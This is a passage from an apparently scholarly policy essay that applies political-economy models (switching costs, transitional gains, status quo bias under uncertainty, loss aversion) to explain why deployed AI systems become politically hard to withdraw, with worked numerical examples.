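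Their answer is that firms invest to benefit from a policy. In their model, a firm chooses between two lines of business, one of which a government policy favours, and pays a cost *s* whenever it switches. Let *G* be the extra profit from the favoured line while the policy is in force. The policy is worth *G* − *s* to a firm in the other line, because the firm must switch before it can benefit. It is worth *G* + *s* to a firm that has already switched, because without the policy that firm would lose *G* and have to pay to switch back. After switching, a firm will therefore pay 2*s* more to keep the policy than it would have paid to get it.

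Suppose a hospital group could earn an extra $5 million by using an AI system for its records, and that switching to or from the system costs $3 million. Permission to use the system is worth $2 million to the group before adoption and $8 million afterwards. If an effective lobbying campaign costs $4 million, the group will campaign against withdrawal even though it would not have campaigned for approval. In the model, politicians also become easier to persuade after adoption, because they care about total wealth as well as contributions, and withdrawal would waste another $3 million on switching.

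In the model, past policy has no effect on present policy when switching is free. Opposition to withdrawal should therefore be greatest where users have invested most in one system. A hospital that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its records around a system has much more reason to fight its withdrawal than a firm that can replace one language model with a rival's by changing a few lines of code.

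The result also depends on the public being unorganized. Coate and Morris note that if citizens could lobby too, policies that cost citizens more than the firm gained would not survive. Olson's argument about free-riding gives some reason to think citizens usually can't.

They conclude that a policymaker who expects a policy to become permanent may refuse to introduce it, even if a temporary version would benefit everyone. Similarly, a government that doubts it could withdraw an AI system has a reason to forbid even a trial. Companies that want early permission might therefore gain from making later withdrawal easier, though they would be tempted to break that commitment once they had permission.

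### The transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that many government programmes designed to help an industry do not seem to make the people in it better off. His explanation in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) is that the first beneficiaries collect the gain and later ones have to pay for it. Law & Liberty's *The Transitional Gains Trap* gives the example of a city that limits the number of taxis by requiring each to have a medallion.

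Suppose a taxi medallion brings its owner an extra $10,000 a year and investors expect a 10% return. Its price will rise to about $100,000. The original owner, who received it for almost nothing, can sell it and keep the gain. The buyer earns $10,000 a year on $100,000, which is no better than other investments. If the city then abolishes medallions, the buyer loses the whole $100,000, despite never having made an unusual profit and perhaps never having lobbied for the restriction.

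If medallions cost the public more than they are worth to the owners, the public could in principle buy the owners out and still gain. Munger (2018) argues in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* that the trap persists because a promise of compensation is very hard to make credible. The owners would have to give up something valuable in return for payments that a later government might stop.

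An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes that taxi owners deserve compensation. It found that medallion prices already reflected the risk of deregulation. Buyers did worse than normal if a reform cut their income in the first 19 years and better than normal if it came after year 20. This is a good argument about fairness, but it does not make owners any less likely to fight deregulation, because even those who paid a fair price lose income when it happens.

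Shares in AI companies raise the same problem, although their value comes mostly from a product rather than a government privilege. If a company is worth $400 billion with its main system in service and $100 billion without it, investors who put the chance of withdrawal at 10% will pay $370 billion. They earn a normal return on average, but a withdrawal would cost them $270 billion. The founders and early backers who sold to them may lose nothing.

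Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Such a sale can shift the financial risk of withdrawal from venture capitalists to pension funds and small savers, who are more numerous and attract more sympathy. In Callander's terms, this gives the industry greater numbers and a better message as well as more money.

A government could shrink these losses by announcing early, and credibly, when it would withdraw a system. If investors in the imaginary company came to believe there was a 50% chance of withdrawal, they would pay only $250 billion for it and would lose $150 billion if the system were withdrawn. But the announcement would cost existing shareholders $120 billion, so they would oppose that too. The announcement would be much easier to make before the shares had risen.

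Employees, as well as shareholders, can fall into the trap. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, applied the argument to American state universities, whose first graduates profited from the scarcity of their degrees. That advantage disappeared as more people enrolled, but closing a university would still have hurt whichever students were enrolled at the time. Similarly, the first workers to master an AI tool may earn more for it. Later workers spend months learning the tool just to keep up, and withdrawing it makes that effort worthless.

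### Computing contracts as political stakes

AI companies have also signed decades-long contracts for computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

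Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate it would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes for the next twelve months. A company in this position might not survive a long suspension of its main products unless investors lent it more money or its suppliers agreed to wait for payment. It can tell legislators this, and its suppliers have strong reasons to support it.

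The total could turn out to be higher or lower. An earlier version of the filing put it at $895.4 billion, excluding an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total, nearly a quarter, was subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. Anthropic might be able to avoid some of that spending if a government withdrew its models.

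These figures don't measure what a withdrawal would cost. If the government withdrew one model, Anthropic could use the same computers to run another. If it withdrew all of Anthropic's models, rivals would probably want much of the capacity. Only a withdrawal of advanced AI in general would leave most of the computers without a buyer at close to the contract price, and chip makers, data-centre owners and their lenders would then share the loss. The contracts therefore strengthen opposition to broad withdrawals more than to narrow ones.

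### Taking away is different from giving

Politicians' incentives also change after deployment. Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, argues that cutting a social programme is politically different from creating one. Governments could claim credit for introducing pensions and unemployment insurance. When they tried to cut these programmes, they had to avoid blame, because the losses were immediate and fell on particular groups of voters, while the gains were diffuse and uncertain.

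The programmes had also created groups that defended them. By the late 1980s, AARP had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300. Such organizations could protect a programme even after the unions and parties that had fought for it declined. People had planned around the programmes, too. Where current workers fund current pensions, a move to private saving would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own.

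Pierson chose four countries where radical welfare cuts seemed likely (Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden) and found mostly modest ones. In four years, Sweden went from the largest budget surplus among the rich democracies to the largest deficit, more than 14% of national income. Its centre-right government reduced unemployment benefits from 90% to 80% of previous earnings and raised the retirement age from 65 to 66, but it left the structure of the system alone and still lost the next election. Britain changed its earnings-related state pension more dramatically, and that pension dated only from 1975 and was far from mature. This single case is some evidence for acting early.

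The comparison with AI is imperfect because a business that loses one AI system can often buy another, whereas a pensioner cannot get the same pension from another government. Pierson's evidence therefore applies best to a withdrawal broad enough to remove the substitutes. It also suggests that when withdrawal is too painful, governments will restrict a system instead, perhaps by limiting who can use it or requiring more safeguards. These measures could be adequate for dealing with misuse, but they would work poorly for a system that is dangerous whoever uses it.

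Pierson found that cuts were easier when voters could not see them clearly, for example when a government let inflation erode the value of a benefit. A public agency can similarly withdraw an AI system by letting its contract lapse. But this takes time, and a government that believes a system is about to cause a disaster has to act quickly and publicly.

### Growth also creates opponents

The argument so far covers only the supporters that an industry gains as it grows. Wider use of AI also creates more potential opponents, including people who have lost work to it or been harmed by it, residents of towns near data centres, and competing developers. If opponents multiplied as fast as defenders, deployment would not make withdrawal harder. The 2026 elections give this objection some support, since the industry's spending grew while the public became more hostile.

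The strength of the objection depends on the type of harm. When a system is already injuring people, wider use adds victims as well as users, and some of the victims will organize. A speculative catastrophe has no victims until it happens, so a system whose only serious danger is of this kind will keep gaining defenders as long as it works well. The systems that could do the most harm are therefore the hardest to withdraw.

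Many of the industry's opponents also want something other than withdrawal. Residents who vote down a data centre stop a new building, but existing models keep running elsewhere. Withdrawing an AI system may not give a replaced worker the job back if the employer has already reorganized and would have to pay to undo the change.

Rival companies would welcome an order to withdraw a competitor's system, but Callander gives a reason to expect less help from them as the industry develops. Early entrants can lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach and shut out alternatives, which gives later entrants a reason to imitate them. If they do, a dangerous flaw in one company's system is more likely to affect the others, and a government that finds it will have fewer safe substitutes to offer users.

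Companies may also use their own AI systems to win back the public. Few other industries sell a product that could be used to argue for keeping it. Barnett cites a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. One site is little evidence of whether such persuasion would work nationally, and voters who discovered it might become angrier.

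### Preserving the power to withdraw

Callander proposes two remedies, both meant to let the industry grow commercially without becoming politically dominant. One is to give authority over AI to an independent agency at the start. Legislative rules such as the US Senate's filibuster would make it hard for the industry's allies to overrule the agency later. In the invented example, an agency that kept the late chance of acting at 0.5 instead of 0.2 would raise the chance of a late withdrawal to 0.45, and waiting for better evidence would then be worthwhile.

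The industry may capture the agency. Callander thinks a new body dedicated to AI would be less vulnerable than an old one. A cheaper alternative is to make one existing agency clearly responsible for AI, so that companies cannot look for the friendliest of several regulators. Under either arrangement, much of the expertise the agency needs would be inside the companies, and the rules that protect it from interference would still protect it if it were captured.

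The other remedy is to shape the industry so that the sources of political power are not concentrated in the same firms, for instance by separating the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a popular message. Callander hopes that divided firms would compete in politics and reveal what they know about the technology while lobbying against each other. But separate companies can still fund the same trade association or super PAC, and would have good reason to if a withdrawal threatened all of them. The separation would also have to come early, because an already powerful industry would fight it too.

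## How uncertainty about who gains favours keeping AI

Many people would not know whether a withdrawal would help or hurt them, although explanations based on lobbying assume that they would. A translator who uses an AI system every day might earn less without it, or might earn more because clients could no longer use it instead of hiring a translator. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that this kind of doubt can defeat a change that would benefit most people, even if nobody lobbies against it.

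### Fernandez and Rodrik's model

Their argument concerns *individual-specific uncertainty*, in which people know how many of them will gain from a change but not which ones. They imagine a two-sector economy in which a reform would certainly help the 40% of people who work in one sector. Of the 60% who work in the other, exposed sector, a third would move to the favoured sector and gain, and the rest would stay and lose. Overall, 60% would gain 0.2 each and 40% would lose 0.2 each, an average gain of 0.04 per person.

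If everyone knew their own fate, the reform would pass by 60 to 40. But the exposed workers cannot tell which third of them will gain, so each expects

(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) = −0.067.

They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 to 40, even if everyone knows that a majority would be glad of it afterwards. The voters in the example are rational and indifferent to risk, so the result does not depend on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

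Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that most of them will regret. In a second example, 90% of people work in the exposed sector. Under the reform, 70% of the population would lose 0.067 each and the other 30% would gain 0.3 each. An exposed worker has a 2 in 9 chance of gaining and an expected gain of about 0.015, so everyone votes in favour.

The second mistake is easier to correct. Once a reform is in force, people find out whether they have gained or lost, and the disappointed 70% can repeal it at the next vote. When voters reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds however often they vote. The model has a status quo bias because voters eventually repeal the reforms they adopted by mistake but never discover the ones they rejected by mistake.

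Fernandez and Rodrik thought this explained why businesses in several countries opposed opening the economy to trade, then became the policy's strongest defenders. Authoritarian governments imposed the change in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. The pattern fits Fernandez and Rodrik's model, but it would also fit Coate and Morris's argument that firms defend a policy because they have invested to benefit from it.

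### A vote on withdrawing an AI system

Suppose 60% of voters use an AI system at work, and a government asks all voters whether to withdraw it. The amounts below are invented, but the proportions come from Fernandez and Rodrik's first example.

| Group | Share of voters | Yearly effect of withdrawal | Does each member know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do not use the system | 40% | Gain $300 | Yes |
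| Users who would do better without it | 20% | Gain $300 | No |
| Users who would do worse without it | 40% | Lose $300 | No |

Each user has a 1 in 3 chance of gaining from withdrawal but expects to lose $100, so the users vote to keep the system. They give up a total gain of $6,000 a year for every 100 voters.

The non-users could try to buy the users' support. If they offered each user $150, users would expect to gain $50 and non-users would still keep $75 each. But users might not trust the offer, Fernandez and Rodrik explain, because after the withdrawal the 60% who had gained would be a majority and could vote to stop the payments.

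Users can also learn without a vote, which the example leaves out. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot saves time can stop using it for a week, and a company can try a competitor's product in one department. Such experiments should remove much of the uncertainty about withdrawing a single product. They reveal much less about a broad withdrawal, because its effects on each person depend on everyone else stopping too. If only the translator gives up AI, that won't show whether clients would return if they had to give it up as well. Individual-specific uncertainty is therefore probably a greater obstacle to withdrawing a whole class of systems than to withdrawing one model.

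### When uncertainty helps a withdrawal

The economist Antonio Ciccone disputed that uncertainty generally works against reform. His working paper *Resistance to Reform* (2001), which borrows its title from the article it criticizes, gives a simple example in which all voters are equally unsure whether they will gain. Each votes according to the average effect on the population, so a reform passes only if it raises total income. If the non-users in the AI vote were as uncertain as the users, everyone would expect to gain $60 and the withdrawal would pass unanimously.

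The withdrawal fails in the original example because the users, who are uncertain whether they will gain, are a majority and expect to lose on average. The non-users are sure to gain, but they are a minority, and the users do not take the non-users' $300 into account. If the users were a minority, or expected to gain on average, their uncertainty would not stop the withdrawal.

Voters who are uncertain how a reform will affect them may pass one that they would have rejected had they known. Ciccone's 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform* also challenged the idea that they will later repeal it, because people adapt to a reform once it has passed. In Fernandez and Rodrik's own model of trade, some workers would have voted against the reform had they known how much it would cost them to change sector. But after the reform has raised pay in the favoured sector relative to their own, some of them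 move anyway. By the second vote they have already paid to move, so they vote to keep the reform, which can therefore last.

A withdrawal could last for the same reason. For example, a design studio might lose an AI system that it would have voted to keep if it had known the cost of replacing it. The studio then retrains its staff to use something else. A year later, it has little to gain from bringing the old system back, and may even oppose its return because competitors would benefit more.

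Ciccone then changed the model so that moving costs nothing and workers learn how good they are at the new job only by doing it. Nobody has a sunk investment to protect at the second vote, and the bias against reform returns. Uncertainty still has the advantage that every reform that passes raises the voters' total welfare, because it screens out reforms that would help a majority slightly but severely harm the rest.

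A withdrawal is thus most likely to last if users must invest heavily in replacing the system. Coate and Morris's model implied that these switching costs also make users fight harder against the withdrawal. If users can return to the old system at no cost, as they often can when the maker runs it on its own computers and only has to restore access, the withdrawal may be easier to begin but will also be easier to reverse.

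### Whether the catastrophe would have happened

So far the voters have agreed about the total effects of withdrawal. When the benefit is speculative, they also disagree about whether there is any benefit at all. Suppose that withdrawing a system for a year would cost its makers and users $40 billion, and that the system might otherwise cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If withdrawal removed the whole risk, it would be worthwhile when the probability *p* of a catastrophe that year satisfied

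*p* × $10 trillion > $40 billion,

which means a probability above 1 in 250.

| Probability believed | Expected benefit of withdrawal | Benefit minus cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $500 billion | +$460 billion | Withdraw |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | +$60 billion | Withdraw |
| 1 in 250 | $40 billion | 0 | Indifferent |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | −$30 billion | Keep |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | −$39 billion | Keep |

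Whether to withdraw a system also depends on how much of the risk withdrawal would remove. If similar systems stayed in use and withdrawal removed only a quarter of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 62.5, and someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 would now want to keep the system. A narrow withdrawal provokes less opposition, but it may also do less to prevent the catastrophe.

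A majority vote does not measure how far each voter's estimate is from the break-even point. If 60% of voters put the probability at 1 in 1,000 and 40% put it at 1 in 20, the system stays, even though their average estimate is about 1 in 49, five times the level needed to justify withdrawal. Averaging is not always the right way to resolve a disagreement, since a few wild estimates can dominate the result. But if the 40% have good evidence, the vote gives no weight to its strength.

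Experience does little to settle the argument. Suppose an official thinks the system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. If the system stays in use for a year and nothing happens, the official should lower the probability of the more dangerous possibility only from 50% to 48.7%. After ten years without a catastrophe, it would still be about 38%, and the expected yearly risk would be about 1 in 50, well above the break-even point. If the official instead withdraws the system, a year without a catastrophe would be expected under either possibility, so it provides no evidence.

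This changes Fernandez and Rodrik's asymmetry. After a withdrawal, people still learn who has lost money or convenience, but not whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Only its opponents gain new evidence for their case, so pressure to restore the system is likely to grow.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) reaches almost the opposite conclusion for a single decision-maker who repeatedly chooses between a risky option and avoiding it. Once this person avoids the risk, they stop seeing outcomes, so they never revise their beliefs and avoid it forever. A withdrawal might last for the same reason if one official decided the matter and nobody could object. In a democracy, though, people who lose from it keep trying to reverse it, and an official who cannot show that the danger was real will find it hard to resist them.

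### Voters who reward relief but not prevention

Spending on natural disasters provides some evidence of how voters treat benefits they cannot see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in each county in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. That is roughly $27,000 for each additional vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

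Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The estimated returns are averages for the projects the government chose, and additional projects might have been less valuable. But they would have to be far less valuable for the government's priorities to make economic sense.

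One possible explanation is that voters cannot see how much worse a disaster would have been without the preparations. This would apply even more strongly to a withdrawn AI system, which might never have caused a disaster. But Healy and Malhotra's tests gave more support to a different explanation. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, and had no detectable effect when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. If voters reward benefits they receive personally, better information about the averted harm might win few votes, because everybody would share the benefit.

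Later surveys are more encouraging. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and to say how they would vote on a dam to reduce flood damage. People who had lived through disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than others, but information about how well it worked and what it cost changed support among both Democrats and Republicans. The 2035 Initiative's brief on research from 2022, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, similarly argues that voters want preparedness more than legislators assume.

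The findings may both be right, because surveys measure what people support, whereas Healy and Malhotra measured what voters rewarded. The surveys give advocates of withdrawal a reason to explain the expected benefits clearly. This is harder for them than for someone advocating a dam, because Bechtel and Mannino could tell people that the river flooded once every ten years, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

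### Why a stake in survival is not enough

Someone might object that the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is not small for anyone. If an AI system could kill everybody, each person has as much at stake as the largest company has, and arguably more. This is right about the size of the stake. But a person's reason to pay for a campaign also depends on how likely they think the catastrophe is and how much their contribution would change the outcome:

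value of contributing = stake × probability believed × influence.

Suppose a woman values her life at $10 million and thinks the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her. Removing that risk is worth $10,000 to her, enough for her to vote for withdrawal and accept considerable personal losses if it happened. Now suppose a campaign asks her for $100. In the earlier invented example, $100 million bought one percentage point, so her gift would raise the chance of withdrawal by 1 in 100 million. That increase is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so people can free-ride even when their lives are at stake.

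Concern for others can change the answer, as it did for the rich donor in that example. If all 250 million adults would value removing the risk at $10,000 each, her $100 produces an expected benefit of $25,000 for the population. She has reason to give if she values a stranger's life at even a hundredth of her own. This may help explain why people who take the risk seriously sometimes give large amounts of money or time.

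### States have more influence than individuals

Unlike an individual, a large state can change the outcome by its decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to stop developing superintelligence. In its model, two rival states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but the winner then has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for both. The key variable is the harm from that catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

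Their formulas predict how two evenly matched states would act if each would gain everything by winning and nothing by losing, and if there were little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to do whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did. If losing the race were only half as bad, these thresholds would fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. A government that took human extinction seriously might well consider the catastrophe worse than any of these thresholds.

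The model shows that racing is not always in a state's interest, contrary to what critics of a moratorium often assume. It is weaker evidence that states will pause. Both states in the model agree that the risk is 15%, so it leaves out the disagreement about probability that divides voters in the catastrophe example. Roussel and colleagues based this number partly on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave such disasters at least a 10% chance, which means around half or more gave a lower chance. Two of the seven researchers who built the model also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

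They acknowledge that they treat each nation as a single rational actor, although politicians facing an election may choose short-term advantages that harm the nation later. Their model also concerns systems that nobody uses yet, so it leaves out existing users' resistance to a withdrawal.

### What a trial suspension could reveal

Suspending a system for a trial period could provide some of the missing information. In the hypothetical vote, every user would learn whether they did better or worse without the system, and 60% of voters would then want to make the withdrawal permanent.

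Unfortunately, users who foresaw this would vote against the trial, because it would probably lead to permanent withdrawal, from which each would still expect to lose $100 a year. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) studies committees that can vote to find out who will win and lose before they approve a project, but with Fernandez and Rodrik's numbers, the users have a reason to refuse the information. A trial is therefore more likely to begin if a regulator can order it without a vote, or if voters disagree about how many people would gain. In the second case, the optimists could support the trial because they hope it will prove them right.

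Fernandez and Rodrik also point out that people who expect a reform to be temporary may not think it worth paying to adapt. A company might wait out a month-long trial suspension instead of retraining its staff, which would make withdrawal look more costly than it would be if permanent. The trial can also make withdrawal look less costly than it would be, if users postpone their most difficult work or find ways around the suspension.

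Italy ran something like an accidental trial of withdrawing AI in 2023. Its data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1 over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) first reported that the output of Italian professionals fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

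A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that study with one of over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no overall change among experienced programmers, who did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose too. The researchers suggest that novices may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they found harder to notice and correct. But *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

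These results support the idea that users do not always know whether a system helps them, and show how much the answer can depend on whom researchers study and for how long. The 2024 study covered only four working days after the ban, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a similar coding tool, or reach ChatGPT through a private network. If legislators had voted in the ban's first month, they might have concluded from the 50% figure that even a short withdrawal was ruinous.

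The American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was even less useful for answering questions about danger. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. When access returned, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the government had still not explained the controls. Customers learned what it was like to lose the models, but outsiders could not judge whether the suspension had reduced any danger, because the government had not said what the danger was.

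No suspension can show directly that a catastrophe would have happened, but a well-designed one could improve people's estimates of the risk. A regulator could suspend a system in some randomly chosen regions and compare the rate of security breaches or other frequent, smaller harms there with the rate elsewhere. It could also test the system in isolation during the suspension. The regulator would need to announce beforehand what it would measure and which results would justify restoring the system, because otherwise each side could choose the evidence that suited it.

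The design that produces the best information may not win the most support. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, argue that gradual reforms can be easier to start, and that governments should order the steps so that each builds support for the next. For an AI system, this would mean beginning with users who are likely to do well without it. But their experience would reveal little about the users who depend on the system most, and a government that relied on this evidence could badly underestimate the harm of withdrawing the system from everyone.

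## How loss aversion favours keeping AI

In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, users keep an AI system because they do not know whether they would be better off without it. But even people who know how a withdrawal would affect them may vote to keep a system that does them more harm than good, because they would mind losing its benefits more than they would enjoy escaping its harms.

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a *reference point*, usually their present situation. They also argued that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, a tendency called *loss aversion*. A studio that lost its AI image editor last month feels deprived, while one that never had the editor does not, although both now have the same tools.

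In 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported that people in their experiments were more likely to choose an option, such as a particular investment, if it was described as what they already had. They called this *status quo bias*. Loss aversion is one explanation, because leaving the present arrangement means giving up its advantages. The cost of switching or the effort of deciding could produce the same bias.

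### How large loss aversion is

Researchers measure loss aversion with a coefficient. A coefficient of 2 means that losing $100 feels about as bad as gaining $200 feels good. For many years they relied on a figure of 2.25, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 from the choices of 25 graduate students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

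The typical estimate is somewhat lower than the average, which a few very high estimates pull up. In a working-paper version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) reported a median of 1.69. They also describe two earlier, narrower reviews. One found an average of 1.31 for gambles, and the other found between 1.49 and 1.73 for consumers' brand choices.

Brown and colleagues left out studies that compare what people would pay for an object with what they would demand to give it up, because most of those studies were not designed to estimate the coefficient. But losing an AI system is more like giving up an object than choosing between gambles, so a coefficient of about 2 is only a rough guide to how strongly people would resist a withdrawal.

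### Voters who would reject a system and then keep it

Alesina and Passarelli (2019), in *Loss Aversion in Politics*, added loss aversion to a standard model of majority voting. Voters choose the level of a policy, *p*, which could be how widely a country allows the use of AI. A higher level brings each voter more benefits, *B*(*p*), and more costs, *C*(*p*), but some voters benefit more or pay less than others. The present level, *s*, is everyone's reference point, and λ is the extra weight that voters put on losses. A voter's satisfaction with a new level is

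*B*(*p*) − *C*(*p*) − λ[*C*(*p*) − *C*(*s*)] if *p* is higher than *s*, and

*B*(*p*) − *C*(*p*) − λ[*B*(*s*) − *B*(*p*)] if *p* is lower than *s*.

Voters feel the added costs as a loss when the level rises, and the forgone benefits as a loss when it falls. Because λ is only the *extra* weight on losses, Brown and colleagues' mean loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955 corresponds to a λ of 0.955, or roughly 1.

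A voter wants a slightly higher level only if the added benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the added cost, and a slightly lower one only if the saving is more than (1 + λ) times the benefit given up. Voters between these two limits prefer the current level. If the median voter is one of them, the policy stays where it is, even if, without loss aversion, that voter would have changed it.

The model becomes simpler if the choice is only whether to have an AI system. If the system brings a voter total benefits *B* and costs *C*, the voter will

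adopt it only if *B* > (1 + λ)*C*, and

withdraw it only if *C* > (1 + λ)*B*.

Suppose *B* is 10, *C* is 15 and λ is 1. The voter would refuse to adopt the system, because 10 is less than 30. If the system is already in use, the same voter would refuse to withdraw it, because 15 is less than 20. The table shows what happens at other costs.

| Cost to the voter, if the benefit is 10 | Better off with the system? | Votes to adopt it? | Votes to withdraw it once in use? |
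|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Between 5 and 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Between 10 and 20 | No | No | No |
| Above 20 | No | No | Yes |

Loss aversion favours keeping AI because companies usually release their systems without a vote, so the public first gets a say when the systems are already part of daily life. If voters had to approve each system before its release, the same bias would work against AI, as in the second row, where it keeps out a system that would have been worth having.

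The result does not depend on lobbying or uncertainty, and Alesina and Passarelli argue that it should appear even in a simple majority vote on a small committee. They also find that loss aversion makes voters who want a change prefer a smaller one. For AI, this would mean more support for restricting a system than for withdrawing it completely.

### Whether a catastrophe counts as a loss

In the yes-or-no version, relief from the system's harms counts as a gain. That makes sense for harms people are already used to, such as a flood of automated spam. But a catastrophe that has not happened yet would take away what people have now. Someone deciding whether to accept that risk is comparing the certain loss of the system's benefits with the possible loss of much more. Loss aversion gives extra weight to both, so its effect cancels out.

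In the earlier example of a possible $10 trillion catastrophe, withdrawal was worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe was above 1 in 250. Loss aversion doesn't change that threshold if people see the catastrophe as a loss, but raises it to about 1 in 128 if they see avoiding it as a gain. Campaigners for withdrawal therefore have a reason to talk about protecting what voters already have instead of promising a safer future.

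Besides loss aversion, Kahneman and Tversky's theory holds that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, which favours keeping the system despite its risks. But it also holds that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which favours withdrawing the system, at least if they accept that the probability of harm is not zero.

### How time and habit change the bias

The pain of a loss fades as people get used to their new situation. Voters who know this can weigh brief discomfort against many years of benefit. In Alesina and Passarelli's model, a voter who will live for *n* periods acts as if the extra weight on losses were only λ/*n*, where a period is the time a new policy takes to become the reference point.

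Suppose the benefit of 10 and the cost of 15 recur every period and the voter expects to live for three periods. The voter now supports withdrawal if the cost exceeds 13.3, so the voter who kept the system in the one-period example would give it up.

However, people often underestimate how quickly they will adapt. Alesina and Passarelli (2015), in an earlier version of *Loss Aversion in Politics*, represent this mistake by a number α between 0 and 1, and the extra weight becomes λ(1 + α)/*n*. If α is 1, the cost has to exceed 16.7 for the voter to give up the system, so the voter keeps it after all. This voter would be better off without the system, but does not realize that they would soon stop missing it.

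The model also implies that older voters will resist a change more, because they have less time to enjoy its benefits. In one example, about 53% of the young want to change a policy but only 23% of the old do, and the policy survives if just one voter in nine is old. This assumes that the two generations have the same material interests. Older people probably use AI less, so they would have less to lose from its withdrawal, and this could easily outweigh the effect of their shorter time horizon.

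Once a new policy becomes the reference point, loss aversion makes people want to keep it instead. Alesina and Passarelli call this the *political endowment effect*. Their main example is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Many polls at the time found more opponents than supporters, but by January 2017, when President Trump was promising to repeal the law, a majority supported it for the first time. They also mention New York City's smoking ban and British Columbia's carbon tax. None of these cases isolates loss aversion, because people also had time to learn what the policies did, and some had gained insurance that they would lose under repeal.

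A withdrawal that lasted long enough could benefit from the same effect. The voter with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 15 would come to see life without the system as normal, and would then reject restoring it, just as they would reject adopting it. Pressure to restore a system builds when nobody can show that withdrawing it prevented anything, and this effect works against that pressure. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for less than three weeks, which was probably too short for most of their users to stop thinking of the models as theirs.

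### How uncertainty changes the bias

Uncertainty can weaken or strengthen attachment to the status quo. In the 2015 version, Alesina and Passarelli consider voters who are used to a safe policy and then find that its results have become unpredictable. Fewer of them want to keep exactly the present level, but they disagree more about how to change it. Some want more of the policy, as insurance against getting too little from it, and others want less, because a smaller amount might turn out to be enough.

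Voters' bias toward the present policy grows if they already expect it to be risky, because any change would expose them to more risk than they have come to accept. If two plans have the same expected result, loss-averse voters always reject the riskier one.

For AI, this suggests that a sudden discovery of danger could weaken people's attachment to a system more than years of warnings, which they may have come to see as normal. But the discovery might not produce a majority for withdrawal, because some voters might ask for more AI to defend against the dangerous system.

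### Why officials fear blame

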